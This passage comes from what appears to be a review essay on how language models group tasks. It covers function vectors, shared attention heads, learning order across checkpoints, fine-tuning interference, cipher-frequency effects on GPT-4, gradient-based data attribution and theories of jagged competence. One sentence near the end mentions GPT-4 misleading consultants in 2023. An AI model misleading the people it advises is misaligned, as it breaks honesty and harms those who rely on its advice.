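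Nadaf also cites an experiment in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all produced the same behaviour. The low cosines between open-ended and multiple-choice questions are therefore weak evidence on their own that a model treats them as different tasks. The experiment with "salty" is stronger evidence because it tested what the vectors did. Nadaf's wordings all asked for the same kind of answer, which may be why the vectors transferred between them so well.

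### Families of relations

People sort relations between words into families. A wheel is to a car as a finger is to a hand, and a banana is to yellow as ice is to cold. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested whether models use the same heads for relations in the same family. They used 19 relations in four families: part and whole, attributes, categories (a sparrow is a bird) and associations (France and Paris).

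Their experiment concerned a particular kind of mistake. After the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a model becomes more likely to continue "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo". For each relation, Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads that most reduce this effect when switched off. They then switched off the same heads on every other relation and measured

R = Δ / D

D is how much the distracting sentence reduces the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and Δ is how much of the lost lead comes back when the heads are turned off. A value of 1 means full recovery, and values above 1 mean the lead ends up larger than it was without the distraction.

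Some relations recover easily whichever heads are turned off, so Zheng and Shi subtracted each relation's average recovery. A set of heads scored 0.51 above that average on the relation it came from, 0.07 above it on other relations in the same family, and 0.05 below it on relations in other families. Belonging to the same human-defined family therefore made a difference of about 0.12. The much larger advantage on the same relation is partly to be expected, since the search had chosen those heads for that relation.

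Heads shared by many relations had a larger effect than the families. A search over a mixture of all the relations found 80 heads with an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 from sets chosen for each relation separately. Of these 80, 75 were also in at least one relation's own set. When Zheng and Shi removed the shared heads from the family sets and replaced them with the next-best heads, average recovery fell from 1.31 to 0.96.

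Benchmark scores across models have a similar structure, with one large general factor and smaller ones that sometimes match human categories. But Zheng and Shi measured what distracts a model, and the same thing can distract a model on two relations even if the model looks up their answers differently. They also had to make debatable decisions about the families, such as including what an object is made of both as an attribute and as a part-and-whole relation.

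### Do similar tasks develop together?

If a model represents two tasks in similar ways, it might also learn them at similar times. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 91 tasks and models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, whose developers had published copies saved throughout pretraining. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as putting a word in capitals or translating it. The other 38 were composites of simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

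Liu and colleagues recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and factual knowledge, and later multistep arithmetic. Even Amber and Crystal, which were trained on very different mixtures of text and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

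The agreement depends on how learning a task is defined. The average correlation fell to 0.53 when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model first reached half of its own best score, instead of a fixed threshold. They argue that this definition is misleading for weak models, which can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. However, the fixed threshold treats all the tasks a model never learns as tied for last. Part of the agreement may therefore come from models failing at the same hard tasks, rather than from learning the others in a similar order.

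In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components, as people would expect. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved giving the first letter of some text.

### Predicting a learning curve

Liu and colleagues then predicted how accuracy on a composite task had changed during training from the learning curves of other tasks. They first scaled the function vectors to length 1 and measured how similar tasks i and j were with

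K(i,j) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ is the distance between the tasks' vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The predicted accuracy on the held-out task c at time t is

â(c,t) = kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y(t)

y(t) lists the accuracies on the other tasks at time t, k lists how similar each of those tasks is to c, and K is the table of their similarities to each other. I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a positive number that keeps the prediction from fitting noise in the other curves.

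The prediction is a weighted sum of the model's accuracies on the other tasks. Tasks that are more similar to c generally get more weight, but two tasks that are similar to each other split some of that weight, because the second adds little information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two other tasks, with similarities to c of 0.9 and 0.6 and a similarity to each other of 0.5. If λ is 0.25, the weights are about 0.63 and 0.23. When the model's accuracy is 80% on the first task and 40% on the second, the formula predicts 59% on c. Earlier in training, when its accuracies were 20% and 0%, the same weights predict 13%.

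On 26 held-out composites, the average R² for each model ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84, and the average error was 7 to 20 percentage points. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual accuracy curves, so it measures whether they have the same shape and can be high even if the prediction is always too low. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so even the curves of unrelated tasks should correlate somewhat. Comparing the predictions with a plain average of the other tasks' curves would show how much the function vectors contribute.

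Much of the predictions' accuracy came from using other composite tasks. When Liu and colleagues predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose to between 19 and 32 points. Some of the composite tasks are also very similar to each other. For example, one is to translate a French word into English and put it in capitals, and another is to do the same with a Spanish word. Most people would pick the Spanish task as the one on the list most similar to the French task. Predictions based on human judgement might therefore be just as accurate, and this would be easy to test.

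The method also can't forecast abilities a model doesn't have. Liu and colleagues computed each function vector only from prompts the model answered correctly, so the model already had to be able to do the task at least some of the time. And a model can learn two tasks at the same time without either one helping with the other, for example because the training text contains many examples of both from the start.

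### When shared components cause interference

Tasks that use the same components can harm each other in training. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of task, with two datasets for each: judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

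To find the components that matter for a task, they blanked out the key words in its inputs and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer. They kept the 400 most important connections for each task and counted how many of them two tasks had in common. Averaging their results for each model gives:

| Model | Overlap, same kind of task | Overlap, different kinds |
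|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 42% | 36% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 37% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34% | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30% | 22% |

Tasks of the same kind shared slightly more connections than tasks of different kinds, so the models' internal structure matches the human categories to some extent. The effects of fine-tuning differed much more between the two groups. Fine-tuning on one dataset raised the score on the other dataset of the same kind in 23 of 24 cases, while fine-tuning on a different kind of task generally lowered the score. In all four models, the drop tended to be larger when the two different kinds of task had more connections in common.

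An example shows how the same amount of sharing can help one task and harm another. Suppose three tasks depend on one adjustable number in a model, which starts at 0.5. Task A works best when the number is 1, task B when it is 0.9, and task C when it is 0. Each task's error is the squared distance between the number and the task's best value. Training on A moves the number to 1, which lowers the error on B from 0.16 to 0.01 but raises the error on C from 0.25 to 1. A fourth task that doesn't use the number isn't affected.

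In this example, sharing a component lets training on one task affect another, but that effect helps only if both tasks need the same change. Cheng, Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their theory of reinforcement learning. A more direct measure would be gradient alignment, which compares the directions in which examples of the two tasks push the weights.

Li and colleagues tested whether the shared components caused the harm. They fine-tuned two of the models again, this time freezing the components that both tasks used. In all nine combinations they report, the score on the other task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. But freezing any large set of components limits how much a model can change, and they report no comparison with freezing an equally large random set. So the result is consistent with interference through shared components, but it doesn't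 show that those components matter more than others.

The answer format a model learns may matter more than how much the tasks' components overlap. In Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on sentiment lowered scores on the other kinds of task by 53% to 99%, while fine-tuning on questions about a passage lowered them by only 2% to 13%. The overlaps were fairly similar, at 26% to 34% for sentiment and 20% to 32% for passage questions. A model that has learned to answer everything with "positive" or "negative" can't translate a sentence, whichever components the two tasks share.

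In this study, human categories were a much better guide than overlap in important connections to whether training on one task would help or hurt another, though tasks in the same category also required the same kind of answer. In GPT-2 Small, SQuAD and CoQA, the two sets of questions about a passage, shared 37% of their most important connections, and training on SQuAD more than tripled the CoQA score. Film reviews shared about as many connections with CoQA, but training on them cut the CoQA score by nearly half.

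## Does the training data explain which tasks go together?

A language model learns most of its abilities from text, so two tasks that people regard as the same can be quite different for a model if one appears in text much more often than the other. Some of the clearest early evidence for this came from simple ciphers.

### One cipher, different numbers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". A person decodes either word by counting each letter back by the shift, so anyone who can decode one can decode the other.

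But some of these shifts are much more common in text than others. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it appears online about 60 times as often as a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the same 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. They told it which shift to use and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with 3 and about 50% with 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with any other shift. Someone who had seen it succeed with 1 and 3 would have expected it to succeed with 2.

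GPT-4 also did better on the common version of other tasks:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

The common formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

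McCoy and colleagues also tested number sorting to check whether sorting in reverse is harder in general. Their sample of web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself.

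Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Its training text may have contained more cipher tutorials than the sample did, or small shifts may be easier because they need less counting. Accuracy also depended on how likely the decoded sentence was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences whose words were in an unlikely order.

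### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the effect?

GPT-4 had to answer immediately in most of these tests. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. GPT-4 got almost nothing right on most shifts when it answered immediately, but averaged 32% accuracy when it worked step by step.

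Its accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, then recovered at the highest shifts. This makes sense if the model can count in either direction, because moving one place forward undoes a shift of 25. The shortest route for a shift of k is then

min(k, 26 − k)

places. By this measure 13 is the hardest shift of all, but accuracy jumped there instead of reaching its lowest point. The other two models showed similar trends.

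GPT-4's written steps suggest that it could partly recall the answer when the shift was 13. In 55 of 100 cases with common words and a shift of 13, it made a mistake in its steps but still reached the right answer, compared with 34 of 100 with a shift of 4.

Reasoning models do much better. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that it did about as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. But it got nearly everything right, which could have hidden a difference. When sorting was made harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning when it joined the second letters of words than when it joined the first letters, though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% and 100%).

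*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested later models on common words in all 25 shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini got 615 of 625 right (98.4%). Even if all ten errors were on the 22 rare shifts, its accuracy on those would be 98.2%. GPT-4o averaged 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44%.

No published cipher test seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026. These models are far more capable than o3-mini, so the failures on simple ciphers are a poor guide to what current models can do. Frequency may still affect how much reasoning a model needs, or how well it does on harder problems.

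### Rare tasks and larger models

The cipher experiments can't prove that frequency caused the differences, because the researchers didn't control GPT-4's training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters from scratch and added two invented tasks to the training text at chosen rates, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

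In both tasks, 100 arbitrary tokens stood for numbers. One task was to tell which of two tokens came first in a hidden order, and the other was to add them on a scale that wraps around like a clock. Half the examples were kept for testing, so memorising the rest wasn't enough. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller models did. This is strong evidence that frequency matters, because the task stayed the same while its frequency changed.

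Huang and colleagues explain the result with a simplified mathematical model in which each task depends on a set of features. A feature's usefulness is

u = πλ

where π is how often the task appears and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A model with room for N features does best by keeping the N most useful ones.

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and has two features, with λ equal to 1 and 0.25. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, with λ equal to 1. The usefulness of the three features is 0.9, 0.225 and 0.1. A model with room for two features learns both features of the common task and nothing about the rare task, even though the rare task needs only one. A model with room for three features learns both tasks.

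A small model can also forget a rare task between examples, because training on common tasks overwrites what it learned. A larger model has the capacity to learn the common tasks well, and further training on them then changes its weights less. In line with this, Huang and colleagues found that models learned a task less well when its examples came in widely spaced bunches, even with the same total number of examples.

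If this holds more generally, it helps explain why abilities occur together across models. If only large models learn two rare tasks, scores on both will rise together even if the tasks are unrelated. A model may also learn one task and fail a nearly identical one because only the first is common in text. In both cases, human judgements of similarity would be misleading. However, the largest model in the experiment is tiny by current standards, so many tasks that were too rare for it to learn may be common enough for a leading model to learn.

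### Measuring what models have read

Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers have to infer what a model was trained on from indirect signs. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured how well 32 models predicted words in a large collection of web text. A model that predicts a passage well was probably trained on similar text. For each of 89 benchmarks, they picked out the words whose predictability best matched the models' scores on that benchmark. They treated two benchmarks as similar if the same models predicted both sets of words well.

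This measure partly agreed with human categories. Benchmarks meant to test the same broad ability had an average correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.105 for benchmarks of different abilities. Mathematics and logic had a correlation of 0.21, while programming overlapped least with the other abilities. But logic benchmarks overlapped more with tests of following instructions than with each other.

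The models' scores were highly correlated across almost all pairs of benchmarks, especially pairs from the same collection or with the same question format. For example, scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark.

Because the method chooses from billions of words using only 32 models, some words will match the scores by chance. Wu and colleagues report that their results held up in several checks, including one on models they had not used to choose the words. But a model may still predict a passage well because it is better overall, rather than because it saw more text of that kind.

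### Tracing an answer to its training examples

Data attribution estimates how much a training example affected a model's answer. The most direct way is to retrain the model without that example and compare the answers, but retraining for each of millions of documents would take far too much compute, so many methods use gradients instead.

An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how the model's error on that example would change if the weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a model takes one small training step on example z, its error on another example z′ changes by approximately

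−η g(z) · g(z′)

where g is the gradient, η is the size of the step, and the dot is the same product as in the formula for the cosine.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (3, 1) for z and (2, −1) for z′. The dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so a step of size 0.01 on z lowers the error on z′ by about 0.05. If the gradient for z′ were (−2, 1), the same step would raise its error by about 0.05. A method called TracIn adds up such estimates over copies of the model saved during training.

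*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied data attribution to pretraining documents and found that a document showing how to carry out a procedure often influenced many reasoning questions of the same type. We would expect this if models learn methods from text and can apply them to new questions. It also fits the fine-tuning experiment in which transfer followed the solution method more than the topic.

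### Task or answer format?

Data attribution can also be misleading about what two tasks have in common. For example, tests of factual knowledge are often multiple-choice, so their gradients might be similar because of the facts or because of the lettered answers. Kim, Jung and colleagues separated these two possible causes in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026).

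They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, questions about a passage, school mathematics, science and predicting a program's output. They rewrote the questions from each one in seven answer formats, which gave 35 datasets. The formats fell into three classes:

- Judging an answer, with "true" or "false", or "yes" or "no".
- Choosing one of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- Giving the answer as JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

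They computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset and measured the alignment between two datasets as the average cosine between their examples' gradients. They left out the weights tied to individual tokens so that datasets couldn't match just because their answers used the same letters.

The raw averages are hard to compare because gradients from single examples are noisy, and some datasets are noisier than others. Kim and colleagues assumed that each gradient is a signal shared by the whole dataset plus random noise. The noise lowers the average cosine between two datasets, but it also lowers the average cosine between examples within each dataset, so the within-dataset figures show how much to correct for. The corrected alignment is

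c(A,B) / √(c(A,A) × c(B,B))

where c(A,B) is the average cosine between examples from A and B, and c(A,A) is the average between different examples within A. Suppose the averages are 0.04 within A, 0.09 within B and 0.024 between them. The square root of 0.04 × 0.09 is 0.06, so the corrected alignment is 0.024/0.06, or 0.4.

Different benchmarks in the same format class had a corrected alignment of about 0.4, while the same benchmark's questions in different format classes had an alignment of about zero. By this measure, arithmetic with lettered answers was more similar to trivia with lettered answers than to arithmetic with true-or-false answers. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from the earliest saved copies in pretraining to the finished models.

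Format also affects which training examples developers choose. Kim and colleagues studied the data selected by LESS, a method that uses gradients to find fine-tuning examples for a target test. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, lettered answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the full pool.

Answer format also had large effects in the transfer matrices and on the attention heads that most affect a model's answers. But this experiment measured gradients, not transfer. An alignment of zero means that one tiny training step on the first dataset would barely change the model's loss on the second, whereas fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that training on data in the right format often improves test scores.

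Most of the answers were also very short. If the right answer is "B", the gradient mainly reflects how to produce that letter, and the model has no worked solution to learn a method from. The results therefore don't contradict Ruis and colleagues, who studied how pretraining documents influence what models write. Researchers could compare the two studies directly by repeating the experiment with long worked solutions in several formats, then fine-tuning on each dataset to see whether alignment predicts transfer.

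### Why is competence jagged?

Frequency in text is one possible explanation for jagged competence, in which a model does well on some tasks but fails others that seem similar or easier. Several other explanations also concern what models are trained on or how well they learn it.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that training data mostly records what people produce and leaves out the thinking behind it. An essay, for example, seldom shows its author noticing a bad argument and changing course. They therefore expect models to be weak at abilities that leave few traces in text, such as monitoring their own work, changing strategy and understanding other people's feelings.

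As an example, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build an app for practising chess endgames. The models could program the board and movable pieces, but often included impossible positions. They could have used a chess library to check the positions but didn't. All three models date from 2025, and the researchers expect newer ones to fix this particular problem.

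Mineault and colleagues also compare how quickly success falls for models and people as tasks get longer. If every minute of a task carries the same risk h of a fatal mistake, the chance of success on a task lasting t minutes is e^(−ht). The 80% time horizon is then ln(1.25)/ln(2), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The ratio is instead about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. They attribute the more gradual decline for people partly to people catching and correcting their own mistakes.

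Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some long tasks are easy and some short ones are hard, average success will fall gradually with length even if nobody corrects a mistake. So the ratio is weak evidence that models lack a particular mental ability.

The strongest evidence against their view may be ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. Changing strategy is one of the abilities on their list, and players need it to work out unfamiliar rules. They say the large neuroscience datasets that could teach such abilities don't exist yet. But during 2026, models went from almost complete failure at the games to a perfect score, though in an adapted setup. Models evidently didn't need those datasets for this test, but they may have learned something similar from written reasoning.

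Gans, who compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, offers a more abstract explanation. The AI estimates any answer it doesn't know from the nearest ones it does, and its expected squared error at a task is

ab / (a + b)

where a and b are the distances to the nearest known points on either side. In the middle of a gap 8 units wide, the error is 4 × 4/8 = 2. In the middle of a gap 2 units wide, it is 0.5. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap and every error, but the first error is still four times the second. Gans therefore expects bigger models to be more accurate but just as uneven in relative terms.

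The ciphers show how much this depends on how we order the tasks. If we order them by shift, a shift of 2 is directly between two that GPT-4 could decode, so its error should have been low. Yet GPT-4 did about as badly as it did with a shift of 8, which is in the middle of a much wider gap between shifts it could decode. Gans doesn't claim that tasks have this particular order, but the theory can't predict individual failures until someone finds the right order. The theory also places the known points at random, whereas Huang and colleagues found that models learn common tasks first.

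Tsiokos (2026) studied a possible cause in networks small enough to check thoroughly, in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* In each round of a game, the network saw weights placed in five slots and had to predict the category of the next board. The correct prediction depended on a switch. A heavy total in the first slot turned the switch on, a light total turned it off, and a medium total left it unchanged. A perfect player needs to classify the first slot's total and remember the switch, and can ignore the other four slots.

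The networks learned to predict very accurately on average, and they kept little information beyond what the task required. A simple detector could recover the first slot's total from their internal activity 97% to 98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5% to 10% of the time.

The networks still failed on some specially constructed sequences. The correct probabilities for the three categories are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. The largest errors were about as big as the difference between these two sets of probabilities, as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. They also tended to misclassify totals close to the cutoffs between light, medium and heavy.

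Giving the networks the exact totals removed most misclassifications when the totals were in a convenient form, but some failures remained. Tsiokos concludes that imperfect learning of the intermediate step explains only part of the jaggedness, and leaves open whether this holds for larger systems. Something similar could explain the cipher results. A model can learn which letter replaces which in a shift of 13 without learning to count through the alphabet, and those letter pairs don't help it decode a shift of 2.

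Another explanation is that developers concentrate training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. Mineault and colleagues make the broader point that progress is fastest where both data and ways of measuring success are plentiful. The explanation fits METR's finding that models can finish a week of programming but design evaluations that METR's staff don't find useful. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was already failing at rare ciphers and misleading consultants in 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

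These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns of failure and suggest different remedies:

| Explanation | Where models should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity in text | Tasks with few examples | More examples or a larger model |
| Unrecorded thinking | Tasks that rely on thoughts people don't write down | Records of people thinking aloud, or of their eye movements or brain activity |
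| Gaps in knowledge | Tasks far from any the model knows | More knowledge, though relative unevenness remains |
| Partly learned steps | Cases that training rarely tests, such as those near a cutoff | Teaching the step directly and using its result in the answer |
| Training on checkable tasks | Tasks that no program can mark | Better ways to score those tasks |

Success at programming is weak evidence for any one explanation because code is common in text, programmers often explain their steps, and programs can check the results. Sorting words in reverse is a more useful test because it is rare in text but easy to check. GPT-4 did badly at it and o1-preview did well, which suggests that rarity caused the early failure and that later training overcame it. But o1-preview also reasoned before answering, so this comparison can't separate the effect of its training from that of having more time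 to work.

Researchers could test the explanations more directly by extending the experiment by Huang and colleagues. They could add an invented task to two models' training text at the same rate. One model's text would include only the answers, and the other's would also include written reasoning. If only rarity matters, both models should learn the task equally well. If the lack of written reasoning matters, the second model should do better. They could then train both models with reinforcement learning on other tasks that a program can check, and see whether the difference disappears.
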